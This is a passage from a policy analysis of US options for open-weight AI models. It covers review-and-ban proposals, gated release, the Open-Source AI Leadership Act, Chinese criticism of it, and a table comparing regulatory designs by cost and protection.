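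He also wants the government to ban models that fail the review. He answers the objection that attackers would download them anyway by arguing that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He expects a banned model to remain available in the same parts of the internet as stolen credit cards, but to be unattractive to ordinary users.

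That is probably true of amateurs but not of many professionals. Alibaba runs its own model library, ModelScope, in China, and a determined group can share the files privately. MacCarthy accepts that facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks, and thinks Washington would have more leverage if every model had to meet American safety rules to enter the American market.

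Chinese developers have some reason to care about the American market, where cloud companies sell access to their models. But they earn little when an American firm downloads the weights, so losing the downloads would hurt the firm more than the developer. A foreign developer that ignored the conditions would still have users in other countries, while an American developer that failed to meet them would have none. The conditions work better if they apply to the companies that host models, since those companies must comply no matter where the weights came from.

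Petropoulos and colleagues suggest stricter release conditions for more capable models. Stronger models would need better safeguards before release, and developers might share the strongest weights only with verified users for approved purposes. Those users would keep some of the benefits of holding the weights, such as keeping their data private and inspecting the model. This arrangement would be fragile because the weights could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

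### Helping American open models instead

Some opponents of restriction want the government to compete with Chinese open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, would direct the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models. The department would look for barriers to their use, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help them, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a statement by the bill's sponsor. The department would also have to assess foreign adversaries' models for risks to data, supply chains and national security, and compare their cost and performance with those of American models.

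Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the bill on August 27, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. The full Energy and Commerce Committee would have to act next. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will control both houses in the next one.

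The statement describes no subsidies or computing power for developers, so the bill offers less than the national programme the House chairmen proposed in November. It defines a qualified model as one that "U.S. persons" develop and make available. It is unclear how that definition would treat an American model, such as Cursor's Composer 2, that is built on a Chinese one. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models.

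Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the bill a double standard in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, objecting that Washington would promote its own models while publicizing the risks of others. The criticism has some force because, according to Evans's summary, the bill requires risk assessments only for foreign adversaries' models. Buyers would learn more if the department ran the same tests on American models.

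Support for American open models could help the businesses that use them, since these models seem safer in some ways. In a 2025 evaluation by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an AI agent, at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. A bank that switched from DeepSeek to gpt-oss would gain some protection, but attackers could still choose to run DeepSeek's model themselves.

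The other evidence concerns why American developers publish so few open models. In *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, published in Mint, investors at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in AI companies, blame regulation. They single out SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in September 2024, which in their account would have made open developers monitor and control what others did with their models. Meta published some of its strongest Llama models while the bill was pending, and it kept Muse Spark's weights private in April 2026, when by the investors' account the White House supported open models. Commercial reasons explain that timing better than fear of regulation. If so, removing legal barriers will achieve less than paying for open models or guaranteeing them customers. The investors also want federal agencies to publish the AI tools they build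 under open-source licences, which would cost little.

### The designs compared

The table assumes that the United States acts alone and that Chinese developers keep publishing.

| Design | Lawful use | Competitiveness | Adaptation | Protection gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay every release | Small loss that recurs each year | American open models fall further behind | Little lost, and defenders can prepare | Ends when a foreign model catches up |
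| Publish older models on a schedule | Gains | Probably gains, if the models are strong enough | Small gain | None against misusers, but labs can cooperate against theft |
| Limit on size or computation | Large models lost whether or not they are dangerous | Hurts the biggest open developers | Little lost | Misses small and specialized models |
| Ban models that fail a capability test | Small loss, including some harmless models | Loss grows if foreign developers skip the tests | Public sees most capabilities, but not the most dangerous | Good against amateurs until an equal model appears abroad |
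| Filter the training data | Small loss in biology, large in security work | Little change in biology | Little lost | Raises an attacker's costs, but covers few subjects |
| Review open models without banning any | Little lost beyond the delay for testing | Small cost, heavier for small developers | Gains if the results are public | Mostly against accidents in ordinary use |
| Support American open models | Gains | Gains if the government spends enough | Little change | Protects users from insecure models and does little about attackers |
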